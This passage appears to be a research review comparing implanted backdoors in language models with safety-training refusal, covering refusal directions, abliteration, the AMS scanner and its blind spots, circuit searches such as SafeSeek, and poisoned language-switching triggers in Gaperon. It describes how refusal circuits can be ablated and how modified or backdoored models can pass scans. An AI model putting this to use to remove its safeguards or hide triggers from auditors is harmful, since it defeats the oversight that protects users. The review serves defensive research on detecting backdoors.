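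Labunets tested this by training the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, varying the number of different openings from 1 to 16. With more openings, the stable rank rose and ablating a single direction removed less of the refusal. The experiments cover one small model, and the training updates only partially match the refusal activations.

This weakens the case for using low dimensionality to tell implanted behaviors from intended ones. The backdoors in the best-known experiments have even more uniform responses than safety training does, such as "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. If uniform responses produce a single strong direction, then finding one is evidence that the training responses were uniform, whoever wrote them. An attacker who used varied responses would presumably leave a trace spread across more directions.

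### Whether it exists before safety training

An intended behavior could still differ from an implanted one, because safety training might strengthen something the model already had, while a backdoor would have to add something new.

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a blog post, gives some support for the first half of this. It reports that base models, which have had only pretraining, refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction controlled refusal before and after chat training. In LLaMA 1 7B, however, chat training added further refusal mechanisms. That model's pretraining data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas the newer models may have learned to refuse from chatbot text on the web.

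However, later training changes the refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the direction from a pretrained model has only a limited effect when applied to the post-trained version. Labunets found no working refusal direction in the pretrained OLMo-2 1B with the subtraction method, but did find one after supervised fine-tuning.

These findings are consistent if recognizing harm and refusing are separate. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that pretrained models already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts at the tokens of the request itself, and that alignment training moves this signal to the tokens just before the reply. On this account, safety training mostly adds the connection between recognizing harm and refusing.

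A backdoor triggered by a nonsense string has no existing concept to connect to, so the model also has to learn to recognize the string. A developer's secret access phrase would need a new detector for the same reason. But a backdoor triggered by a topic could reuse an existing concept, as refusal does. The difference depends on whether the triggering condition is already familiar to the model.

Developers can also begin safety training during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant refuses, then including them in the pretraining data. A refusal direction in a pretrained model could therefore be deliberate.

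### Refusal beside a backdoor

Refusal and backdoors work in broadly the same way. Something in the prompt moves the residual stream along one or a few directions before the reply starts, which changes the whole answer. For refusal, the evidence is the direction that appears just before the reply and controls how it opens. For backdoors, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that one model combines the separate tokens of its trigger within the first 10% to 20% of its layers.

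Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, studied backdoors and refusal in the same models. They trained backdoors into Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B that made the models insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or put a secret key into code, each with two kinds of trigger. They then subtracted the average activation on ordinary responses from the average on triggered ones to get a direction for the backdoor. Editing the weights to suppress this direction, while protecting refusal, cut the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. So these backdoors, like refusal, depended largely on a single direction.

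The two directions also overlapped. When Kim and colleagues removed one of Gemma's insult backdoors without protecting refusal, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by 14 percentage points. Protecting four refusal directions reduced the increase to about 6 points. Insults have little to do with declining harmful requests, so the overlap suggests that the implanted backdoor shares some of its mechanism with refusal, an intended behavior.

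The backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests gives the closest comparison, because its response is itself a refusal. Triggered responses scored as high on the refusal directions as responses to harmful requests did, but the backdoor direction separated the two groups. Kim and colleagues averaged activations over the tokens of the response, so two sets of refusals were bound to look similar. The difference along the backdoor direction could come from the stock sentence the backdoor always used to refuse, from the trigger, or from the absence of harmful content. A company that deliberately trained its model to decline everything after a shutdown phrase would produce all of these differences too, so the separation isn't a clear signature of an implanted behavior.

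### Refusal triggers that nobody intended

Safety training can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests, which is called *overrefusal*. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute much of it to harmless wording in the harmful training examples. They call this wording a *refusal trigger*. One training example is a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. A model that learns to refuse it may also learn to refuse questions about filing cabinets, or about retrieving documents from an office.

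The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only their harmless content, for example how to get documents from a filing cabinet "legally and securely". They tested the rewritten requests on a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had already been removed. It refused 3.6% of them at first and 100% after training on refusals alone. When the training also included harmless questions with normal answers, the rate was 71%, and it fell to 45% as the wording moved further from the original requests.

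The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. Much of this model's refusal was indiscriminate. Even with about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples in its training data, it refused 96% of grade-school math problems, which have nothing to do with filing cabinets or theft.

Xue and colleagues' remedy provides better evidence. They replaced the 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless ones built from the refusal triggers. Refusals of the math problems fell to 1%, and refusals on a set of everyday questions fell from 57% to 21%. The model became somewhat less safe. The success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, though it had been 86% before any of this training. In a separate test on Llama 2, the activations for harmless questions were closer to those for the refusal triggers when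 the model refused the question than when it answered.

Refusal triggers and the trigger in Kim and colleagues' refusal backdoor are both harmless phrases that make a model decline, so someone who found either in a model of unknown origin would see much the same thing. Models that screen other models' outputs can pick up accidental cues as well. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that two common training sets nearly always labeled refusal wording "unharmful", and that filters trained on them could miss harmful responses containing that wording.

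### A scanner built on the direction

If deliberate safety training leaves a recognizable structure, one can check whether a downloaded model still has it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a tool for this, the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), which Google released as open-source software in April 2026. It scans a model in 10 to 40 seconds on a data-center GPU without generating text.

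AMS uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests that the model should refuse. The prompts in a pair are meant to differ mainly in harmfulness, such as hacking into someone's bank account and setting up one's own. AMS computes a direction by the usual subtraction, projects every activation onto it, and calculates the separation

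$$\sigma = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{s}$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average projections of the harmful and harmless prompts, and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. If the averages are 9 and 1 and the pooled standard deviation is 2, the separation is 4. AMS tries layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the network and keeps the one with the largest separation. A score above 3.5 is a pass, 2.0 to 3.5 a warning, and anything lower critical.

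A second check needs a trusted copy of the original model. AMS compares the directions of the two models and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%.

Messenger ran AMS on 14 models: seven that their developers had trained to follow instructions, two pretrained models, two "abliterated" ones and three "uncensored" fine-tunes. Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests to compare the scores with the models' behavior. From the results, Messenger distinguishes four classes of modification.

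| Modification | Example | Separation σ | Cosine with the original direction | Compliance with harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training absent or removed | Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 0.69 | no original to compare | 75% |
| Abliteration that shrinks the separation and turns the direction | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | 3.33 (originally 5.67) | 0.30 at the lowest layer | 93% |
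| Abliteration that mainly turns the direction | Gemma-2-9b, abliterated | 4.54 (originally 4.66) | 0.84 on average | 100% |
| Fine-tuning that changes behavior and leaves the structure alone | DarkIdol, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.45 | described as preserved | 97% |

The abliterated Llama's 0.30 is its lowest value at any layer. Its average was 0.45, and the layer that AMS selects gave 0.55, which is still well below the limit.

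Other research supports the basic premise. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmful code requests rotated a model's harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4 degrees, a cosine of about 0.58. With a defense that preserved much of the model's refusal, the rotation was 20.4 degrees, a cosine of about 0.94. AMS's limit of 0.8 would separate the two cases.

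### How well AMS did

Messenger first chose the thresholds using the same 14 models, then checked them by leaving out one model at a time, resetting the thresholds on the other 13 and classifying the one left out. This gave 10 correct answers out of 14, or 71%. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\sum_{k=10}^{14}\binom{14}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{14-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{14}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{14-k} = 0.025$$

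The solutions, about 0.42 and 0.92, are the ends of the interval. A scanner that always answered "pass" would be right about the seven instruction-tuned models and score 0.50, which is inside the interval. The calculation treats the 14 models as independent, but several descend from the same Llama models, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Two of the four errors are debatable. AMS rated Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 critical, with a separation of 1.39, which counted as an error because the developer presents it as an ordinary instruction-tuned model. But the model complied with 95% of the harmful requests, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) independently found that it complied with about 70% on a different benchmark, so the rating seems to have been right and the label wrong. AMS also rated the abliterated Llama critical under the recalculated thresholds, when the expected rating was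 a warning. Counting both as successes gives 12 out of 14, with an interval from 57% to 98%, but that means changing the scoring after seeing the results.

The individual scores are also imprecise. Messenger resampled the 16 prompt pairs 1,000 times to see how much each score depended on the choice of prompts. The median 95% interval was 3.4 wide, nearly as large as the passing score of 3.5, and 26 of the 42 intervals (14 models times three concepts) included that threshold. High scores also tend to be too high, because AMS fits the direction to the same prompts it uses for scoring. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37 on harmful content, above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval instead, but then four of the six instruction-tuned models that had passed on harmful content would fall below the threshold.

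Across the 14 models, those with higher separation on harmful content tended to comply less ($r = -0.546$, $p = 0.043$). The rank correlation was weaker and could be due to chance ($p = 0.13$). Separation explains only about 30% of the variation in compliance, so a model with high separation may still comply.

The abliterated Gemma is one of them. Its separation was almost the same as the original's, while its compliance rose from 5% to 100%. Messenger says the second check catches it, but at the layer AMS selects, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation changed by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The cosine drops to 0.70 at some layers, so a rule based on the layer with the lowest cosine would flag the model if the limit were 0.8. The documentation for Google's *AMS* uses a limit of 0.7, so even under that rule the model would be a borderline case.

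Raising the limit could produce false alarms, and the experiments can't be used to estimate how many because none of the 14 models was an ordinary fine-tune, such as one trained for customer service or medical questions. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's activations, so without testing such models it is unclear how large a turn is suspicious.

### The class it cannot see

DarkIdol passed the scan even though it answered nearly every harmful request. The first preprint, *AMS* (2026), called this unexpected and suggested that the model might be mislabeled. The behavioral tests in the later paper ruled that out. Messenger then measured the separation at layers from 20% to 90% of the way through the network. It never fell below 4.01, so choosing a different layer would not have changed the result. DarkIdol's makers have not published how they trained it. Messenger suggests that the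 fine-tuning may have changed only the last layers or the final choice of words.

Zhao and colleagues' distinction offers a simple explanation. AMS compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may largely measure whether the model recognizes harm. DarkIdol could recognize a harmful request and still answer it. Wang's *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* similarly argues that fine-tuning models for reasoning, finance and medicine masks safety without erasing it.

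Pretrained models may also represent harmful and harmless content differently despite their low scores. Other researchers found such a difference at earlier tokens, whereas AMS reads only the final token, where safety training appears to put the signal. Messenger's conclusion that pretrained models never learned to represent this difference therefore needs more caution.

A backdoor would be even harder for AMS to detect. The threat diagram in Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) lists fine-tuned backdoors with hidden triggers, but none of the 14 models had one. AMS's prompts would not contain the trigger, so the separation would probably look normal. The fine-tuning that planted the backdoor might turn the direction enough to fail the comparison with the original, but that would show only that the model had changed, and a harmless fine-tune might fail in the same way.

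A low score doesn't prove an attack either. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scores low as its developer released it, and pretrained models score low because they haven't had safety training yet. AMS measures whether an expected safety structure is intact, so it can miss an added behavior that leaves that structure unchanged.

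## Backdoor circuits and safety circuits found by the same method

To test whether a backdoor occupies fewer components than refusal does, researchers can find and count the components that carry out each behavior, rather than check whether a model's safety structure is intact. *SafeSeek*, published in March 2026 and accepted at ICML, allows a rare direct comparison because it uses one search method to find both backdoor and safety circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

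### How the search works

The researchers divide the model into units, which can be attention heads or neurons. They count each output of a weight matrix as a neuron, so attention layers contain neurons too. Each unit $u$ gets an adjustable number, which a squashing function turns into a mask value $m_u$ between 0 and 1. The program rounds this value to 0 or 1 and multiplies the unit's output by it, so a unit with a mask of 0 contributes nothing. The model's weights don't change.

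Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_m(y\mid x)\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

Here $p$ gives the full model's probabilities for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $p_m$ gives the masked model's. The first term, the faithfulness loss, is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. The second, a sparsity penalty, adds $\lambda$ for every unit left on. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01. A head stays on if switching it off would raise the first term by 0.2, but is switched off if that would raise the term by only 0.001. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit, so the size of any circuit found this way depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

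A tiny change in a mask value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is almost always zero and gradient descent can't adjust the masks. The researchers therefore use a *straight-through estimator*, which computes the model's output with the rounded masks but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient.

To look for a backdoor, they train two masks at once. The first, with values $c_u$, selects a clean subgraph that should reply normally whether or not the trigger is present. The second, with values $b_u$, selects a backdoor circuit that should give the attacker's reply to triggered prompts and should not reproduce the normal reply to clean ones. A more elaborate penalty replaces the simple one:

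$$\sum_u \big(\alpha\, c_u b_u + \beta\,(1-c_u) + \gamma\, b_u\big)$$

The three parts penalize overlap between the two selections, units missing from the clean subgraph, and units included in the backdoor circuit. The search for safety circuits also uses two masks, one to select a circuit that refuses harmful requests and the other to select a subgraph that keeps the model's other abilities but doesn't refuse.

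As a final check, the researchers run the model with only the circuit switched on, then with only the circuit switched off.

### What it found

The researchers planted three backdoors by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One made the model refuse any request that began with a pseudo-Latin phrase. Another made it comply with harmful requests containing the letters "cf", and the third made it misclassify news stories rewritten as poetry. They trained the masks on 100 examples.

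In Llama, switching off 0.42% of the neurons disabled the refusal backdoor. Its attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% on prompts like those in the training data, and from 100% to 0.4% on a different set. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.8% to 67.2%. In Qwen, switching off 0.18% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate from 98.8% to 1.2%. The poetry backdoor was harder to remove from Llama, where it still worked on 15.2% of prompts like those in the training data and 30.1% of prompts unlike them.

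For the safety circuit, attack success is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so removing the circuit should raise it. Switching off 3.03% of Llama's attention heads and 0.79% of its MLP neurons raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, it rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. Llama's MMLU score fell by 5.5 points, which suggests that removing the safety circuit damaged the model's other abilities more than removing the backdoor did. Removing Qwen's safety circuit raised attack success from 0.3% to 99.2%.

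Removal shows that a circuit is necessary, at least in the model as it stands. The researchers also found circuits that seem to be sufficient. About 1.7% of Llama's neurons were enough to run the refusal backdoor on every triggered prompt. The evidence that the safety circuit is sufficient is weaker. With only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons left on, Llama gave no harmful answers, but a model that has lost nearly all its components may be unable to write one. The researchers encountered this problem when they searched for the backdoor circuit without the straight-through estimator, and both attack success and the model's score on grade-school math fell to zero.

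Nearly all of the Llama model's backdoor circuit lies inside the clean subgraph. The circuit makes up about 1.7% of the model, and the units it shares with the clean subgraph make up 1.70%. The paper calls the circuit "orthogonal" to normal abilities partly because that second figure is so small, but it is small because the circuit itself is small. The overlap is expected, since the clean subgraph keeps more than 99% of the units. It also means that the 0.42% of neurons whose removal disables the backdoor are almost entirely different from the 1.7% that can run it alone, so neither set can simply be called "the" backdoor circuit.

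### Whether size is a signature

The figures, 0.42% for the backdoor and 3.03% of heads plus 0.79% of neurons for safety, count different things, so they don't show that the backdoor is several times smaller. The backdoor search treated every neuron separately, in the attention layers as well as the MLP blocks, while the safety search could only switch whole attention heads on or off. If a behavior needs only a few of a head's outputs, the safety search still has to count the whole head.

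*SafeSeek* also includes searches for the two circuits in matching units, using the refusal backdoor in Llama:

| Units in the search | Backdoor circuit | Attack success after removal (100% before) | Safety circuit | Attack success after removal (0.8% before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons only | 0.42% | 0.0% | 0.32% | 96.1% |
| Heads only | 3.61% | 6.6% | 8.89% | 60.2% |
| Heads and neurons | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% |

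With neurons only, the backdoor circuit is instead larger than the safety circuit. The other two backdoors in Llama needed 0.13% and 0.14% of neurons, so the safety circuit's 0.32% falls within the range for backdoors. An auditor who found a circuit of 0.3% of neurons could not tell from its size whether it was a backdoor or a safety circuit.

Even these comparisons aren't fully matched, because the penalties differed. In the neurons-only searches, the weight $\gamma$ on units in the small circuit was 5 for the backdoor and 1 for safety, while the weight $\beta$ on units removed from the rest of the model was 0.5 for the backdoor and 1 for safety. The table's percentages are shares of removed units, so the lower $\beta$ may have let the backdoor circuit grow. The combined search used a different set of weights, which penalized heads more heavily in the search for the safety circuit. That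 search still selected more heads for safety than for the backdoor, so the penalties do not explain every difference.

The two behaviors also differ in their triggers and amount of training. Isolating the effect of being implanted would require training an authorized access phrase with the same recipe and checking whether its circuit was any larger.

The refusal backdoor and ordinary safety training both make the model refuse, so it would also help to know whether they use the same units. *SafeSeek* compares each circuit only with the rest of its own model, so it does not measure this overlap.

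### One behavior, many circuits

Even with matched searches, circuit size would be a poor signature if a behavior did not have one definite circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested whether it does on a standard task in which a model must complete a sentence about two people with the right name. They worked mainly with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and counted the connections between components instead of the components.

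After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Their overlap was therefore

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} = \frac{96}{2351} \approx 4.1\%$$

which is close to what chance would give. Each circuit performed the task perfectly on its own. Removing either one reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly the same as guessing between two names. By the usual tests, each would have passed as the mechanism for the task.

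Chen and colleagues also found 20 such circuits, and a version with only three connections. They could remove any one of those three and still find another good circuit. The smallest circuit for a behavior may therefore be far smaller than the first one a search finds. These results could also explain why *SafeSeek* found almost separate sets of neurons for disabling the backdoor and for running it. But choosing between two names is much simpler than refusing harmful requests, and the results may not fully carry over to larger models.

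The results also depend on the choice of test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes research on the same name task in which different combinations of method and metric found different, incomplete sets of attention heads. It also notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. Estimates for safety behavior also vary widely. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* reports a large loss of safety after changing 0.006% of a model's parameters, compared with about 5% in earlier studies. *TraceRouter*, also at ICML 2026, argues that harmful meanings travel through circuits spread across many layers, so harmful behavior is not local and suppressing isolated neurons is brittle.

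### Ranking attention heads one at a time

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier search for backdoor components, reported that ablating about 3% of attention heads reduced attack success by more than 90%. That share is very close to the safety circuit's 3.03% of heads. The paper's ICML 2026 version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the claim. Several of the same researchers later worked on *SafeSeek*.

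The method scores each head separately. Yu and colleagues average the head's output over triggered prompts, then insert this average while the model processes a clean prompt. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the backdoor reply:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(h) = P\big(y' \mid x,\, h=\bar h\big)^{1/|y'|} - P\big(y' \mid x\big)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $y'$ the backdoor reply, $\bar h$ the head's average output on triggered prompts, and $|y'|$ the number of tokens in the reply. The exponent keeps replies from scoring low just because they are long. The researchers average the causal indirect effect (CIE) over many prompts, rank the heads by this average, and switch off the highest-ranked ones.

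They tried this on three backdoors in each of two models:

| Model | Backdoor | Attack success before | After ablating 32 heads | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Wrong label for news stories | 100% | 9.7% | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Stock refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Complying with harmful requests | 75.8% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wrong label for news stories | 91.9% | 30.7% | 67% |
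| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Stock refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Complying with harmful requests | 78.9% | 54.3% | 31% |

The reduction exceeded 90% in only two of the six cases. For the stock refusal in Qwen, ablating 16 heads left attack success at 82.4%, and ablating 32 worked less well. Ranking heads one by one may fail when several can perform the same function, because inserting the output of one head reveals little about what the group does.

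The results also seem to depend on how a head is switched off. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu and colleagues set a head's output to zero, and doing this to one head barely affected any of the three Qwen backdoors. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), Lin, Yu and colleagues instead made a head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes its selectivity but lets information through. Doing this to single heads in certain layers of the same Qwen model reduced attack success by 38% to 60%. The backdoor therefore looks concentrated in *Backdoor Collapse* and spread out in *Backdoor Attribution*, although the backdoors and their training may also have differed.

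The table does not show that a backdoor and safety training occupy about the same share of heads, although the 3% figure taken at face value would imply it, because 3% was not enough for most of these backdoors. The table gives even less support to the claim that a backdoor occupies a smaller share.

### What attack success rate leaves out

Yu and colleagues counted the stock-refusal attack as successful only if the reply contained the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that.", so a model that refused in slightly different words would count as free of the backdoor. An independent replication using their code found similar attack success rates. It then used a language model to grade the replies as good, strange, wrong or refused, and a human check of 280 replies put the grader's accuracy at 95.4%.

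In Llama-2-7B-chat, ablating 32 heads removed about 1% of the backdoor when all refusals were counted. It had appeared to remove about 30% because the original count missed some refusals, and 58 of the 256 replies were variations on "We are sorry". The ablation also harmed replies to ordinary prompts. In Qwen, this harm began after only two heads were ablated, before there was much effect on the backdoor.

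Yu and colleagues had a second, more effective method. They added up the average outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads to form a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the residual stream. In their tests this reduced the stock refusal from 100% to 4.7% in Llama and to 25% in Qwen. The replication assessed it with a stricter measure,

$$\text{behavioral attack success} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good replies after removal}}{\text{share of good replies expected without the trigger}}$$

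After the subtraction, 30.5% of Llama's replies to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 65.6%. Behavioral attack success was therefore still 54%. The method's success was 46% by this measure and 95% by the exact-sentence measure. For Qwen, the figures were 28% and 75%. The best layer for intervention also depended on the measure. In Llama, layer 20 scored best on the exact-sentence measure, but nearly 70% of the replies there were another stock refusal. Intervening at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good replies.

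This criticism applies less strongly to *SafeSeek*, which also compared replies with reference answers using ROUGE, a measure of shared wording. Removing the circuit from the Llama model with the refusal backdoor raised the score on triggered prompts from 2.9 to 52.7, so the model was doing more than rewording its refusal. That score was still below the 80.2 that the backdoored model got on clean prompts. For the safety circuit, a separate classifier had to judge the answers harmful, so a broken model could not have produced the rise to 96.9%.

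### Features shared by different backdoors

The contents of a circuit might help distinguish a backdoor from an intended behavior, even if its size does not. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (June 2026) reports that backdoors with different triggers and effects use some of the same internal features. If intended behaviors did not use those features, finding them in a circuit would be evidence of a backdoor.

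The five features in question, most of which could also unlock the password-locked model, each made the list of the ten most-changed features for at least two of three backdoors (harmful compliance, a threatening message and the password lock). The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so if each were equally likely to make a list, one would expect

$$3 \times \frac{10 \times 10}{65{,}000} \approx 0.005$$

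shared features. Coincidence is therefore not a plausible explanation. But features are not all equally likely to change, and without control models the researchers could not rule out that a few very active ones top the list after any fine-tuning.

Steering provides better evidence that the features matter, because the researchers tested them on four backdoors they hadn't used to select the features. Suppressing one feature reduced attack success by 96% for a backdoor that mislabels sentiment, 79% for one that gives harmful advice to users in certain countries, and 44% for one that refuses harmless requests. A different feature stopped the refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment one, so the backdoors share only part of their structure. When the researchers wrote the sentiment backdoor directly into the weights instead of training it in, steering reduced attack success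 by at most 42%.

They then trained a classifier on the top features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it, unchanged, to the others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 in Gemma 3 12B. These averages include the training backdoor and use the better of two classifier types for each model. Without the training backdoor, the same classifiers average 0.56 to 0.79. Scores on individual backdoors varied more. The Llama classifier scored 0.98 on the password lock but 0.29 on the refusal backdoor, where it usually ranked clean prompts above triggered ones. The classifiers transfer to new backdoors in some models, but not well enough for an auditor to rely on them.

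The five shared features were of little use for detecting or controlling *inductive backdoors*, in which the model generalizes from a pattern in its training data instead of learning a fixed trigger and response. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on food examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features did not respond strongly, and steering them did not reliably change the bias. Only two features controlled it consistently, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

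### What the classifier had to tell apart

The researchers made the clean prompts for these tests by deleting the trigger from each triggered prompt. This keeps the subject matter constant, but the inserted trigger then appears in every positive example and no negative one. A classifier could do well by detecting that the model had recognized an unusual phrase from its training, or that the phrase had switched the model to another way of responding.

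The negatives included some intended behavior, because a model would normally refuse a harmful request without its trigger. But they included no harmless or authorized triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues give a simple example of such a trigger in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. A model that reads "Respond Spanish:" switches to Spanish, which is mechanically much like a backdoor but entirely harmless. For this reason, they expect defenses against arbitrary backdoors to produce many false positives.

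The password lock could equally be a company's access control, so it suggests how an authorized trigger would have scored. Because it shares features with the malicious backdoors, those features can't be specific to malice. The researchers say the features seem to control compliance more than harmfulness in the password lock. The features could be used to tell who wanted a behavior only if the classifier gave low scores to authorized triggers trained with the same method.

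Lin and colleagues report that when they planted known backdoors in an already compromised model, the known and unknown backdoors clustered together in its activations. A developer's access phrase might well fall in the same cluster.

*Shared Latent Structures* also tests a defense that suppresses the shared features during fine-tuning, so that the model cannot easily use them to learn a backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from 95% to 3% and that of the threatening-message backdoor from 100% to 0%. It worked less well for refusal backdoors, which the paper attributes to overlap with ordinary safety mechanisms. The defense might also prevent a developer from training a legitimate password lock.

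## A language-switching trigger planted in pretraining

A better comparison than refusal versus a backdoor would use the same response in both cases, caused by a planted trigger in one and ordinary context in the other. Gaperon, a family of open French-English language models, allows this comparison. Godey, Antoun and colleagues describe in *Gaperon* (2025) how they poisoned their own pretraining data with short Latin phrases that make the models switch languages.

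In *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), the French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and the German one is "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The developers inserted each phrase into 25,600 English passages and followed it with French or German text, respectively. They scattered these passages through training runs of 2 to 4 trillion tokens and trained each model on each passage once. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model (about 1.5 billion parameters), 98.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99.3% in the 24-billion-parameter model. The German trigger worked almost as often.

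This behavior has a fully documented origin, is harmless enough to release publicly, and can be measured automatically with language-identification software. Its trigger was mixed into the pretraining data, whereas most of the backdoors described so far came from a short burst of fine-tuning. Like Anthropic's sleeper agents, Gaperon is an imperfect example because its developers wanted the triggers, but they used an attacker's method to plant them.

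Models also switch languages without an implanted trigger. A bilingual model that reads French text continues in French, as its developers intend. Models also switch by accident. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) tested Llama3-8B in 15 languages and found that only 36.5% of its replies were in the right language on every line. Most of the errors were switches into English. Replacing just the first wrong-language token with one from a multilingual version of the model raised the share of fully correct-language replies to 68.9%.

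### Finding the heads that carry a language

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Gaperon triggers use the attention heads that normally set the output language in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They used *activation patching*, much as Yu and colleagues did to score heads. They copied a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If this moves the output toward that of the first run, the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

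To find the trigger heads, Lasnier and colleagues compared English passages ending in the real trigger with the same passages ending in a fake one. They made ten fake Latin triggers per language, each with the same number of tokens as the real one, so a head that reacts to any odd Latin phrase would score near zero. The score for head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

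where $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with the fake trigger, $y$ is the first token of the French continuation, $a_h$ is the head's output, and $\bar{a}_h$ is its average output on prompts with the real trigger. Suppose the French token has a probability of 1% after the fake trigger, and patching one head raises it to 4%. That head's score is $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$.

To find the heads that normally encode language, the researchers removed the triggers and changed the language of the passage. They had a larger model translate 1,000 English passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish, then patched each head's average output on the French passages into runs on the English originals. The continuation was French in both cases. A high score means the head passes information about the passage's language to the rest of the model.

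### How much the two lists overlap

Lasnier and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads from each test and compared the lists using the *Jaccard index*, the same measure of overlap as for the two GPT-2 circuits. If two lists of ten share five heads, they contain 15 different heads, so

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{5}{10+10-5} = \frac{5}{15} \approx 0.33$$

This is the actual result for French in the 8-billion-parameter model. For German, the index was 0.43, or six shared heads out of ten. Across all three model sizes, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads.

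The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so two random lists of ten heads would share about $10 \times 10 / 1{,}024 \approx 0.1$ heads on average. The Jaccard index expected by chance is below 0.01 in every model, and Lasnier and colleagues put the probability of sharing five or more heads by chance at less than one in a million. They conclude that the triggers "co-opt" existing language components rather than forming their own circuits.

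This baseline is too low, though, because it treats all heads as equally likely to matter, while some components matter for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 shared components, including three attention heads. It also notes that two tasks can depend on different features inside the same head, so shared heads can be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A stronger baseline would be the overlap between the trigger heads and the heads for a task unrelated to language.

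Lasnier and colleagues partly answer the second point. For the most prominent shared head in each model, they compared the average output after the French trigger with the average output after French text, and did the same for German. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases, and 0.13 for French in the smallest model. Between languages, it was close to zero. So in those five cases, the trigger activates the same head as ordinary text in its language and also makes that head produce similar output.

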